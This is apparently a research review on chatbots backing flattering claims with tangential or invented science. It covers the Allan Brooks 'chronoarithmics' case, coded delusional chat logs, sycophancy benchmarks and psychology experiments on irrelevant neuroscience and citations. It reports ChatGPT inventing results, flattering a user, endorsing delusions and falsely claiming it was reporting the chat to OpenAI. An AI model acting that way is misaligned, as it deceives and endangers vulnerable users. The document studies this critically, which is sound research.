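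This matters for tangential citation because the cold-shower answer also misleads by omission, leaving out the many studies in which people did better on creative tasks with less noradrenaline activity. However, the result does not apply directly, because a contrasting citation in these papers may only name a rival method that the new one improves on, rather than give evidence against a claim.

The models in this experiment also had no user to please, since they were filling gaps in papers by people who had not asked them anything. The extra support may therefore reflect a general tendency to write agreeably. The other audits also did not record what the person asking hoped to hear. To find out whether models offer weak evidence more often when it flatters someone, researchers need conversations that show what the user hopes to hear.

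## Conversation records of flattering claims backed by real science

Since 2025, many conversations in which a chatbot told someone what they hoped to hear have become public, mostly because they ended badly. Users have given their chat logs to journalists, lawyers and researchers. For each record, we can ask which real science the chatbot invoked, whether it described that science accurately, and how it connected the science to the user's idea.

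### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had dropped out of high school and had no training in computer science. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about pi with his son and then asked ChatGPT about it. The conversation lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words, during which Brooks came to believe he had invented a form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments.

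The New York Times reported on the case in detail, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the whole transcript. Long passages also appear in Milton's magazine profile *Man vs. Machine* (2026) and in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint gives only Brooks's side, but it reproduces several messages with their dates and times.

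Brooks proposed that numbers change over time and gain new properties. ChatGPT named the idea "chronoarithmics" and linked it to several real subjects.

| Real subject | What ChatGPT wrote | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | It is a circle's circumference divided by its diameter | Accurate, and an answer to what Brooks had asked |
| Whether nature follows mathematics or mathematics is a tool for describing nature | Nobody knows, and Brooks was "tapping into one of the deepest tensions" | A fair account of an old debate, but no evidence for his theory |
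| The dimensions of the physical world | Mathematics tends to work in two dimensions | False; mathematicians routinely work in four or more |
| Leonardo da Vinci | He had no formal education either | Roughly true, but also true of countless people who discovered nothing |
| The knapsack problem: which items to pack in a bag of limited capacity to get the most value | Letting weights and values change over time allows new solutions | This changes the problem without solving the original |
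| Encryption | Everyone relies on it, and Brooks had "cracked 1024-bit keys" | The first part is true and the second is invented |
| Radio signals from deep space | The theory had decoded one | Invented |

Within about a week, ChatGPT went from explaining pi to inventing results. Sometimes it paired a true statement with an invented one, as when it told Brooks, "Everyone relies on digital security," and then, "You just showed it can be broken."

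The best examples of true but irrelevant support come from messages in which ChatGPT defended itself. When Brooks asked on 13 May whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, ChatGPT replied that if it were only a storytelling engine, he "wouldn't be debugging syntax". Brooks really had been running code, with ChatGPT guiding him step by step. But a program that tests a worthless theory also produces syntax errors, so the debugging had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

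Six days later, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that Brooks had asked for peer review and expert opinion and was not claiming to be a god, then added, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery." Brooks had indeed written to experts, which might be evidence about his state of mind but could not show that the mathematics worked.

In both cases the true statements were about Brooks himself and did not come from the scientific literature. In the published excerpts, ChatGPT never cites a paper or theorem to support chronoarithmics. Real mathematics mostly supplied the subject matter and vocabulary, while the largest claims rested on results ChatGPT had made up. The excerpts are a small part of the conversation, so tangential citations may appear elsewhere.

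ChatGPT also used conditional statements that are hard to call false. When Brooks asked whether the theory solved many mathematical mysteries, it replied that "if we're right in even a partial sense", the theory might offer "an entirely new layer of math". It gave no reason in that sentence to think they were right. According to Milton, Google's chatbot, Gemini, at first responded similarly when Brooks described the theory to it, saying that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. ChatGPT agreed, and when Brooks asked whether it realised what a hype man it had become, it replied, "Guilty as charged, Captain." The reply comforted him only briefly, and he was soon crying and worried that he had lost his mind.

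On 24 May, Brooks asked Gemini again, this time posing a neutral hypothetical about someone who believed they had made such a discovery with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The theory was the same, but Brooks had realised that his earlier questions were leading. The complaint's account of his recovery mentions only Gemini's sceptical answer. Brooks then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT responded that its claims had been "just words".

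Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, reports that Adler measured the flattery by running automatic classifiers on a sample of 200 messages from the conversation. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The classifiers did not check the mathematics, so they would count a correct remark about pi with a compliment attached the same way as an invented decryption.

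Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that these assurances were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

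### Coding 391,562 messages

One case can't show how common these behaviours are. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, which Brooks also used, and 11.8% with GPT-5.

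The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours, such as praising the user or claiming to be conscious. An AI judge then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well it matched each definition. To check the judge, the researchers took 10 messages it had flagged for each behaviour and 10 chosen at random, and had three people label every one. Across all 560 messages, agreement (kappa) was 0.61 among the people and 0.57 between the judge and the majority of them. Agreement was much lower for some of the behaviours most relevant to this section.

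| Behaviour of the chatbot | Average share of its messages | Kappa among people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Brings in metaphysical themes, including pseudoscience | 41.7% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 0.74 | 0.36 |
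| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Explains away counterevidence | 2.7% | −0.07 | not available |

The figure for grand significance is probably too high. The judge flagged 13 of the 20 test messages, but a majority of the three human coders agreed with it on only four of those. If that ratio held across all the logs, the true share would be about 12%, though with so few messages checked, anything from about 3% to 23% is plausible. The coders also disagreed with one another, and there was no message that all three thought ascribed grand significance.

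None of the 28 codes records whether a chatbot appealed to science, or whether that science was relevant. The code for metaphysical themes had the best agreement in the table, but it groups pseudoscience with astrology, telepathy and souls. The code for explaining away counterevidence includes cherry-picking, which a tangential citation can involve, but it applies only when the message explicitly dismisses other evidence. In Moore and colleagues' example, the user's first attempt failed to produce a factor, and the chatbot replied that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification".

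According to the short summaries of the 19 logs, nine involved new pseudoscientific theories. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. In another log, the chatbot made up a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped to develop. A fact-checker who knows some physics could catch both the false science in the first case and the invented science in the second.

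Other messages come closer to tangential support. A user speculated that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Researchers in both fields do study machine sentience, but that is no reason to think stillness matters to it. In another exchange, a user described an energy device, and the chatbot restated the idea as a system that stores magnetic energy "in a stable plasma arc". Magnetic fields do store energy and plasma arcs exist, so the wording makes the device sound like established engineering. But neither message is a tangential citation, because neither cites a finding.

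Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same kind of coded messages to study who influences whom. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which the chatbot and user influenced each other's later messages fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This suggests that the chatbots were not merely echoing their users, but it doesn't show whether scientific language contributed to the influence.

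None of these rates applies to ordinary use. The study covers only people who had reportedly come to harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, so the estimate may be low. Neither source would include someone who gets an overenthusiastic answer about a business plan or a morning routine, though this is probably far more common.

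### Newer models and simulated users

Many of the logs come from models that companies have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them write the next reply in 589 conversation excerpts from 18 of the users. Every model showed less delusional and less sycophantic behaviour than the chatbot in the original conversation, but none was free of it. Larger and newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often when it received more of the earlier conversation.

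Part of the apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They selected stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so even an identical model would tend to look better on a second attempt. When they reran GPT-4o, it too scored well below the original conversations, most of which it had written. The test also left out features of the real product, such as memory of earlier chats, that may have contributed to the harm.

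Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, tests models with a simulated user, so it doesn't rely on people who have come to harm. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, an AI model called Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or brainstorm wild ideas. The model under test talks to this character in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

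Test results depend heavily on the choice of simulated user. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua tested models on characters with mental health problems or in real danger. Claude 4 Sonnet did well with them despite doing badly on Spiral-Bench, and Hua concludes that Claude was susceptible to the specific type of character Spiral-Bench uses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes* describes that character as "a simulated would-be internet crackpot". This character resembles Brooks more than Hua's characters do, so Spiral-Bench is probably the better guide to how models treat speculative theories.

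Test results also depend on how researchers reach the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the chat interface most people use and some through the connection for software developers, which researchers normally use for testing. Two research assistants and an AI judge graded the results, which differed greatly between the two routes. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through the same developer connection two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. A score from one of these tests may therefore be a poor guide to what users saw, even a few months later.

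Kirgis and colleagues graded behaviours including sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions. A chatbot could reinforce a delusion with invented physics or with an accurate account of a real but irrelevant experiment, and would get a bad score either way. To separate the two, graders would have to check long conversations claim by claim, as the citation audits do with single answers, and judge whether each claim is true separately from whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it.

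### When a distant finding is a fair analogy

A ban on mentioning distant findings would also rule out a good way to form hypotheses. In November 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed what lightning had in common with the sparks from his electrical apparatus, including colour, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal attracted the electricity in his apparatus, but he noted that nobody knew whether it would attract lightning. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In May 1752, experimenters in France drew sparks from a pointed iron rod during a thunderstorm.

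Franklin's list gave some support to the idea that lightning is electrical because the similarities were numerous and specific. He also said where the known similarities ended and what would test the idea. A chatbot can do the same with cold showers by honestly presenting the mood study as a reason to run a trial on creativity. The original answer instead used the study to conclude "It probably is."

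The two answers make different claims, which need different amounts of evidence. It can be sensible to test an idea that has a 5% chance of being right if the test takes few resources and success would be valuable. Believing the idea requires much more evidence. A weak finding might therefore help someone choose which hypothesis to test next without giving them much reason to believe it. Including the word "analogy" does not make an answer honest if the analogy is treated as proof a few sentences later.

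ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that they had already tested their discoveries against real benchmarks. It could have offered him a fair analogy for the knapsack problem instead. Researchers already study versions in which weights and values change over time, and his idea might have suggested a way to describe them. ChatGPT could also have proposed running his method on published test problems alongside an existing program.

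A proposed test is therefore only useful if someone carries it out independently of the chatbot. Brooks wrote to many cryptography experts about his theory. One replied and sent some puzzles to solve with it, which would have been a fair test, and then stopped responding.

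## Psychology experiments on irrelevant science

Since 2008, psychologists have tested whether irrelevant science makes an explanation more convincing. They write short explanations, add irrelevant brain science to some of them, and ask people to rate them. Researchers can't make this comparison with chat logs, because no user also received the same message without the science. Most of the experiments involved no AI, but they are the most direct evidence about whether irrelevant science impresses readers.

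### Good and circular explanations

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) used descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with several explanations. The good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while the bad ones were circular and only restated the phenomenon. Both kinds came with and without neuroscience. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The table paraphrases its four explanations, which appear in full in a replication by Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

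| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge; then the same reason | The same statement about brain scans; then the same restatement |

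The statement about brain scans describes where in the brain something happens, but doesn't explain why people misjudge each other. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) reports that expert neuroscientists agreed that the additions did not explain the phenomena.

Three groups rated how satisfying they found the explanations: 81 novices, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course, and 48 neuroscience experts. All three preferred good explanations to circular ones. The neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to the novices and, despite their course, to the students, although 22 students is a small sample. It did not make them more satisfying to the experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained neuroscience.

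These additions are similar to tangential citations because a reader could accept all the information about the frontal lobes and still have no explanation. But the experimenters presented the curse of knowledge as fact and asked participants to judge explanations of it, not whether it exists. In the cold-shower answer, the claim itself is in doubt, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without becoming more confident that the thing it explains is real.

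### Length, direct comparison and jargon

In the 2008 study, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people may simply like long explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately. They took four of the 18 phenomena, padded the plain explanations with empty wording about psychology, and trimmed the neuroscience ones, so that both kinds had a long and a short version. The raters were 204 students and 177 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw explanations of one length, either all with neuroscience or all without, and rated them from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

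| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Adding neuroscience raised ratings by about a third as much as giving a real explanation instead of a circular one. Padding had almost the same effect, and the two effects were independent. Both were small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1.8. The 2008 study found that neuroscience raised ratings most for circular explanations, but the statistical model that best fitted the 2015 ratings did not include this interaction.

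The neuroscience had a statistically significant effect for only two of the four phenomena. One of the others was the attentional blink, in which people miss a second item that appears soon after a first. There the brain information was in a separate sentence, and several participants in a later study wrote that it had nothing to do with the rest. The effect seemed stronger where the wording made the brain part of the cause, as in "the parietal lobe governed the babies' expectations". The words that connect a finding to a claim may therefore matter as much as the finding. But four phenomena are too few to establish this, and Väth and colleagues later put the neuroscience in a separate sentence in every item and still found an effect among less expert readers.

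A second study had about 260 people (255 according to the paper's abstract) choose between a good and a circular explanation of the same phenomenon, or say that the two were equal. People picked the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. The neuroscience seems to have counted in favour of whichever explanation had it, rather than confusing people, since they did well when both explanations mentioned the brain.

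This result came mainly from the students. The Mechanical Turk workers showed no significant difference between the trials without neuroscience and those where only the circular explanation had it. Students were also more likely than the workers to name the brain as a reason for their choice. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others noticed that the neuroscience was irrelevant, including a worker who complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

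The third study tested whether technical vocabulary was responsible. One group read explanations with terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe", and another read the same explanations with plain phrases such as "brain scans". The abstract lists 159 participants, but the methods section lists 170. Jargon made no significant difference. Explanations averaged 0.29 when they mentioned the brain and −0.03 when they did not. The second figure is less reliable because Weisberg and colleagues reused it from their first study instead of recruiting a new group. The new participants had to pass an attention check, which 50 people failed, but the earlier participants did not have to. This weakness doesn't affect the comparison between jargon and plain words.

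The participants' responses were arguably reasonable. A writer who mentions brain scans has perhaps read some research, and so may be better informed. As Grice's work would predict, readers also assume that the scans are relevant because someone chose to mention them. Both assumptions are usually reliable, but they fail when a writer or a model can easily add a mention of a brain region to any explanation.

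### Replications and failures to replicate

Several other laboratories have found the effect. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with 385 students. Superfluous neuroscience raised ratings but superfluous social psychology did not, which is further evidence that length alone can't explain the effect. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments, with about 800 online workers, that repeated the part of the 2008 study that used circular explanations. Ratings were higher with neuroscience in all five, and significantly so in four. Combining these results with the original data gives an average gain of 0.40 on a seven-point scale.

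Väth and colleagues got a more complicated result with biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen, where one of the team, Julia Fischer, had used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture every year since 2008. Each student rated one of the four explanations from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one averaged −0.04 without and 0.07 with. The neuroscience mainly lowered ratings of the good explanation, as it had for the experts in the 2008 study. Results varied so much between classes that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

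The team then ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before collecting data. It used all 18 phenomena and 430 people, whose education ranged from no high-school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. People with less expertise rated explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. The most expert readers rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience. Väth and colleagues see this as broad support for the original finding. But they did not find that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones, which had been a central result in 2008. They also had to stop recruiting before reaching their planned 1,000 people.

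The study also casts some doubt on older results. Average ratings differed about as much between phenomena as between good and circular explanations. An experiment with only a few phenomena could therefore get a different result with a different set, and most of the successful replications draw on the same 18 phenomena.

Researchers disagree more about whether the effect extends beyond neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) proposed that people like *reductive* information, which describes something in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes. They tested explanations of phenomena from six fields, adding irrelevant information from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. People preferred explanations with the added information across the sciences, and the preference was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to psychology.

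In a follow-up, Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which methods would help scientists investigate various phenomena. People mostly chose methods from the phenomenon's own field or the one just below it, and this pattern was especially clear for psychology and neuroscience. This suggests that readers have a sensible idea of which sciences can inform which others, so they could be misled by information that comes from a relevant science but explains nothing.

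Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried to repeat the 2016 result in three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials, and did not find the effect. They conclude that it may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. A conference abstract on the project, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, reports that the results did not differ between politicised and other topics, or between liberals and conservatives.

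FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a student replication project also failed to find the effect. This failure is less informative because the project didn't find a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones either. That preference was very strong in the original study and appears in nearly all the others, so the replication may have been too small or too noisy to detect a subtle effect.

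Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments, with 13,088 participants, on the effect of adding neuroscience to explanations. The average effect was a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = 0.25). If one reader saw an explanation with neuroscience and another saw the version without it, the first would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect. The results varied widely, and a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.22) to a large one (0.72).

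The true average may be lower. More small published studies found strong effects than found none, which often means that null results went unpublished. Bennett and McLaughlin learned of four unpublished studies, only one of which had found a significant effect. They also suggest that the imbalance may instead arise because many of the small studies measured satisfaction, where the effect seems to be larger.

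There is therefore fairly good evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychology more persuasive. The effect is small and clearest among readers who know little about the subject. The evidence that other sciences have this effect is weak, because it comes mainly from one set of experiments that others could not reproduce. The stronger evidence applies to the cold-shower answer, which uses brain chemistry to explain creativity, but not to the chatbot's description of an energy device in terms of magnetic fields and plasma arcs.

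### Satisfaction and belief

Bennett and McLaughlin also compared the experiments by what they measured. After removing eight outliers, they found an effect of 0.28 in experiments where each person saw one version and rated its quality, how satisfying it was, or how well they understood it. In experiments that asked whether people were convinced or agreed with a conclusion, the effect was only 0.09. If this difference is real, irrelevant neuroscience makes people like an explanation more but does little to change their minds.

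However, 11 of the 18 experiments on conviction tested whether a picture of a brain makes a news article more convincing. McCabe and Castel (2008) had reported that it does. Michael and colleagues tried to build on this finding, failed, and then ran ten replications with 1,971 people. Participants read an article about using brain scans to catch criminals, with or without a picture of a brain, and rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. Across the replications and the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study alone.

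The article was already about brain scans, so a picture had little to add. Michael and colleagues suggest that the text may already have swayed readers. Experiments that added text mostly measured satisfaction, whereas the largest set of experiments on agreement added pictures to text that both groups of participants read. The small effect on agreement could therefore come from measuring agreement instead of satisfaction, from adding pictures instead of text, or from both.

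One experiment in the meta-analysis avoids this problem because it asked several questions about the same text. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) had people read a mock news article about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience had no effect on how convincing people found the article and modestly raised their ratings of its quality. It greatly increased how well they thought they understood the research, by 0.94 standard deviations, but did not affect their ability to spot a flaw in it. This supports the view that a text can become more satisfying without becoming more convincing, although it is a single experiment.

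Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that people's satisfaction with an explanation depended more on how much they felt they had learned than on how much they had actually learned. This offers a possible reason why uninformative explanations satisfy people. Someone who reads that noradrenaline affects attention has learned something, and the feeling of having learned may carry over to the question they asked.

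People's existing beliefs may also affect whether neuroscience convinces them. In two experiments by Scurich and Shniderman (2014), *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs, and rated the same study poorly when it did not. No group read a version without neuroscience, so the experiments can't show how much the neuroscience contributed. They do suggest that people will put up little resistance to science offered to support a flattering claim, because they generally want such claims to be true.

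### False stories with scientific references

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, measured belief directly in four preregistered experiments. People in the United States read a false story that cited either scientists or activists. In two experiments, the story said that an invented "Valza Virus" had come from a government laboratory. In one version, scientists at prominent universities described studies that proved this, and in the other, activists made the accusation. The other two experiments used stories claiming that genetically modified food causes tumours. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the article was credible, convincing and probably true, among other things.

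Across the four experiments, people believed the scientific version more by 0.43 standard deviations. The first three also measured general trust in science, with items such as whether scientific theories are trustworthy. The table gives estimated belief for people one standard deviation above and below average trust.

| Experiment | Participants | High trust, story cites scientists | High trust, story cites activists | Low trust, story cites scientists | Low trust, story cites activists |
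|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus | 532 | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2. Virus | 472 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3. Modified food | 605 | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

The scientific references increased belief in the stories among people who trusted science and made no significant difference among those who did not. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience. The table suggests a narrower reading, because people with high trust never believed the stories more than people with low trust did. They were more sceptical than people with low trust when the story cited activists, and most or all of that difference disappeared when it cited scientists.

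People who scored higher on a test of scientific method believed the stories less in all three experiments. One test question asked which evidence would best show that a vibrating dumbbell builds strength. But in the third experiment, the scientific version had a strong effect on high scorers and no significant effect on low scorers. This happened only with an article that described a published experiment on mice in detail. The experiment was real, but the journal had since retracted the paper, and the article didn't mention the retraction. High scorers may have recognised a controlled experiment as good evidence, which it would have been if the study had been sound. The other experiments did not show this pattern, so it may be a chance result.

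The fourth experiment tested a reminder to think critically. Before reading about modified food, some people listed three examples of people needing to think for themselves instead of blindly trusting what they are told. Others listed three ways in which science had benefited humanity, and a control group listed three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the examples of beneficial science and 3.54 after the landscapes. Only the difference between the critical thinking and landscape groups was significant. When O’Brien and colleagues included people who had failed the check, belief was also significantly lower after the reminder than after the examples of beneficial science.

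The reminder lowered belief by a similar amount whether the story cited scientists or activists. It seems to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at judging scientific evidence. Every story was false, so suspicion always led people closer to the truth, and the experiment can't show whether the reminder would also make them doubt a true story backed by good research.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about tangential citations because the stories were false. If scientists really had proved that a virus came from a government laboratory, this would be excellent evidence that it did. Readers wrongly trusted an invented or retracted source rather than misjudging its relevance, and a fact-checker could have corrected the mistake. The scientific references in these stories may have changed belief more than irrelevant neuroscience usually does because they appeared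 to answer the question. The two versions also quoted different kinds of people, so some of the effect may come from scientists' authority rather than the studies they described.

### What carries over to chatbot answers

Chatbot answers are mostly text and often long. In the first 2015 study, padding and neuroscience each independently added a little over 0.2 points, so an explanation with both could gain about 0.45, more than half the difference between a good explanation and a circular one. But the study's explanations were only a few sentences long, and the gains may not keep growing over several paragraphs.

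A chatbot user normally sees one answer, without a second version that leaves out the science. Bennett and McLaughlin found a smaller effect in experiments where each person saw only one version (0.18) than in those where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28). Irrelevant neuroscience works best on non-experts, and people usually ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well. They may also already favour one answer, as in the cold-shower example.

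Raters in preference training do compare answers, much as participants did in the second 2015 study, where adding neuroscience made a circular explanation more competitive. Experiments that combined satisfaction ratings with a direct comparison often found moderate to large effects, between 0.33 and 1.14. Irrelevant science might therefore influence raters more than it influences a model's users. None of these experiments used AI answers or professional raters, so this is only a prediction.

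It is also unclear how much an irrelevant finding changes what people believe. Someone could enjoy the cold-shower answer, feel they understand noradrenaline, and be no more confident that their showers make them creative. To test this, researchers could show people the answer with or without the three studies and ask how likely the claim is to be true. A third version could cite a study that did test creativity, which would show whether readers give relevant evidence more weight than irrelevant evidence.

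## How readers respond to citations and facts in AI answers

Two kinds of research come close to that experiment. In one, researchers compared how people judge AI answers whose citations differ in quality. In the other, they had models try to change people's minds, then counted and checked the facts the models used. Both use text from real chatbots, whereas the neuroscience experiments, which had mixed results, mostly used short texts written by psychologists.

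### Public votes on answers with citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes from a public website of the same name. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Only 19% of the questions were requests for a simple fact. Most needed more, such as analysis, recommendations or a synthesis of several sources, which makes it harder to tell whether a source settles the question.

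The analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. In simplified form, it is:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here *s* is each model's overall strength and *x* is the amount of a feature in its answer, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly having more of that feature than the competing answer is associated with winning, after accounting for the strength of the two models. If β is zero, there is no such association. Miroyan and colleagues put the features on a common scale to make their coefficients comparable.

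Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). To test whether citation quality mattered, the team had an AI judge compare each claim in about 800 of the conversations with the page cited for it. The judge labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit advantage in either kind corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning instead of 50%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

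This is the most direct evidence that people reward irrelevant citations in AI answers, but Miroyan and colleagues stress that it is purely correlational. Answer length may account for part of both coefficients in the support analysis, because the description of that analysis doesn't mention holding length constant. Voters preferred longer answers (the coefficient was 0.334), which have room for more claims and so for more citations of every kind. The votes were also noisy. When three experts judged a sample of 100 pairs, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

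In the examples the team examined, the label "irrelevant" covered invented connections, tangentially related sources and claims that differed slightly from the cited page's content. Many tangential citations would not get this label. Like the audits, this judge would count the three findings in the cold-shower answer as supported, so the coefficient for supporting citations may include some tangential ones.

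Voters seemed to care about the type and number of sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, while those that cited blogs, social media or technical sites won slightly more often. One explanation Miroyan and colleagues suggest is that Wikipedia articles are often long and broad, and so not directly relevant to the question. People may notice when a familiar type of source fits the question badly, even without checking the page. The number of citations mattered most for questions that asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when people wanted practical instructions. This may be because people can judge instructions by whether they work, but have fewer ways to judge an analysis apart from its sources.

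### An experiment with random links

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online, who each typed in ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered each question in up to three sentences. The researchers gave each group's answers either no citations, one or five, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The software found the links by running a web search on the finished answer. Some participants got these links, which the paper calls valid, and others got random links found for other people's questions. Both groups saw only a number in brackets, and the web address appeared if they moved the mouse over it.

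Readers' trust in AI answers averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, so a single citation produced most of the increase in trust.

According to the paper's abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the full text supports this only weakly. In the main analysis, citations added an estimated 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. The paper reports no test of that difference, and its size is unclear because a rough calculation from the average ratings puts it at about 0.26 points.

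The experiment directly compares uncited answers only with answers whose random citations participants had checked. Average trust in the two groups was 7.55 and 7.73, which is not a significant difference. This comparison leaves out unchecked random citations, which were far more common. The main analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although each person stayed in the same group, and this makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people trust answers with citations more, but it doesn't settle whether random citations increase trust compared with no citations.

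Participants checked a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%). A check meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which showed only the source's address, so participants probably read sources for even fewer answers. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts. Finding a random link did not reduce their trust in later answers.

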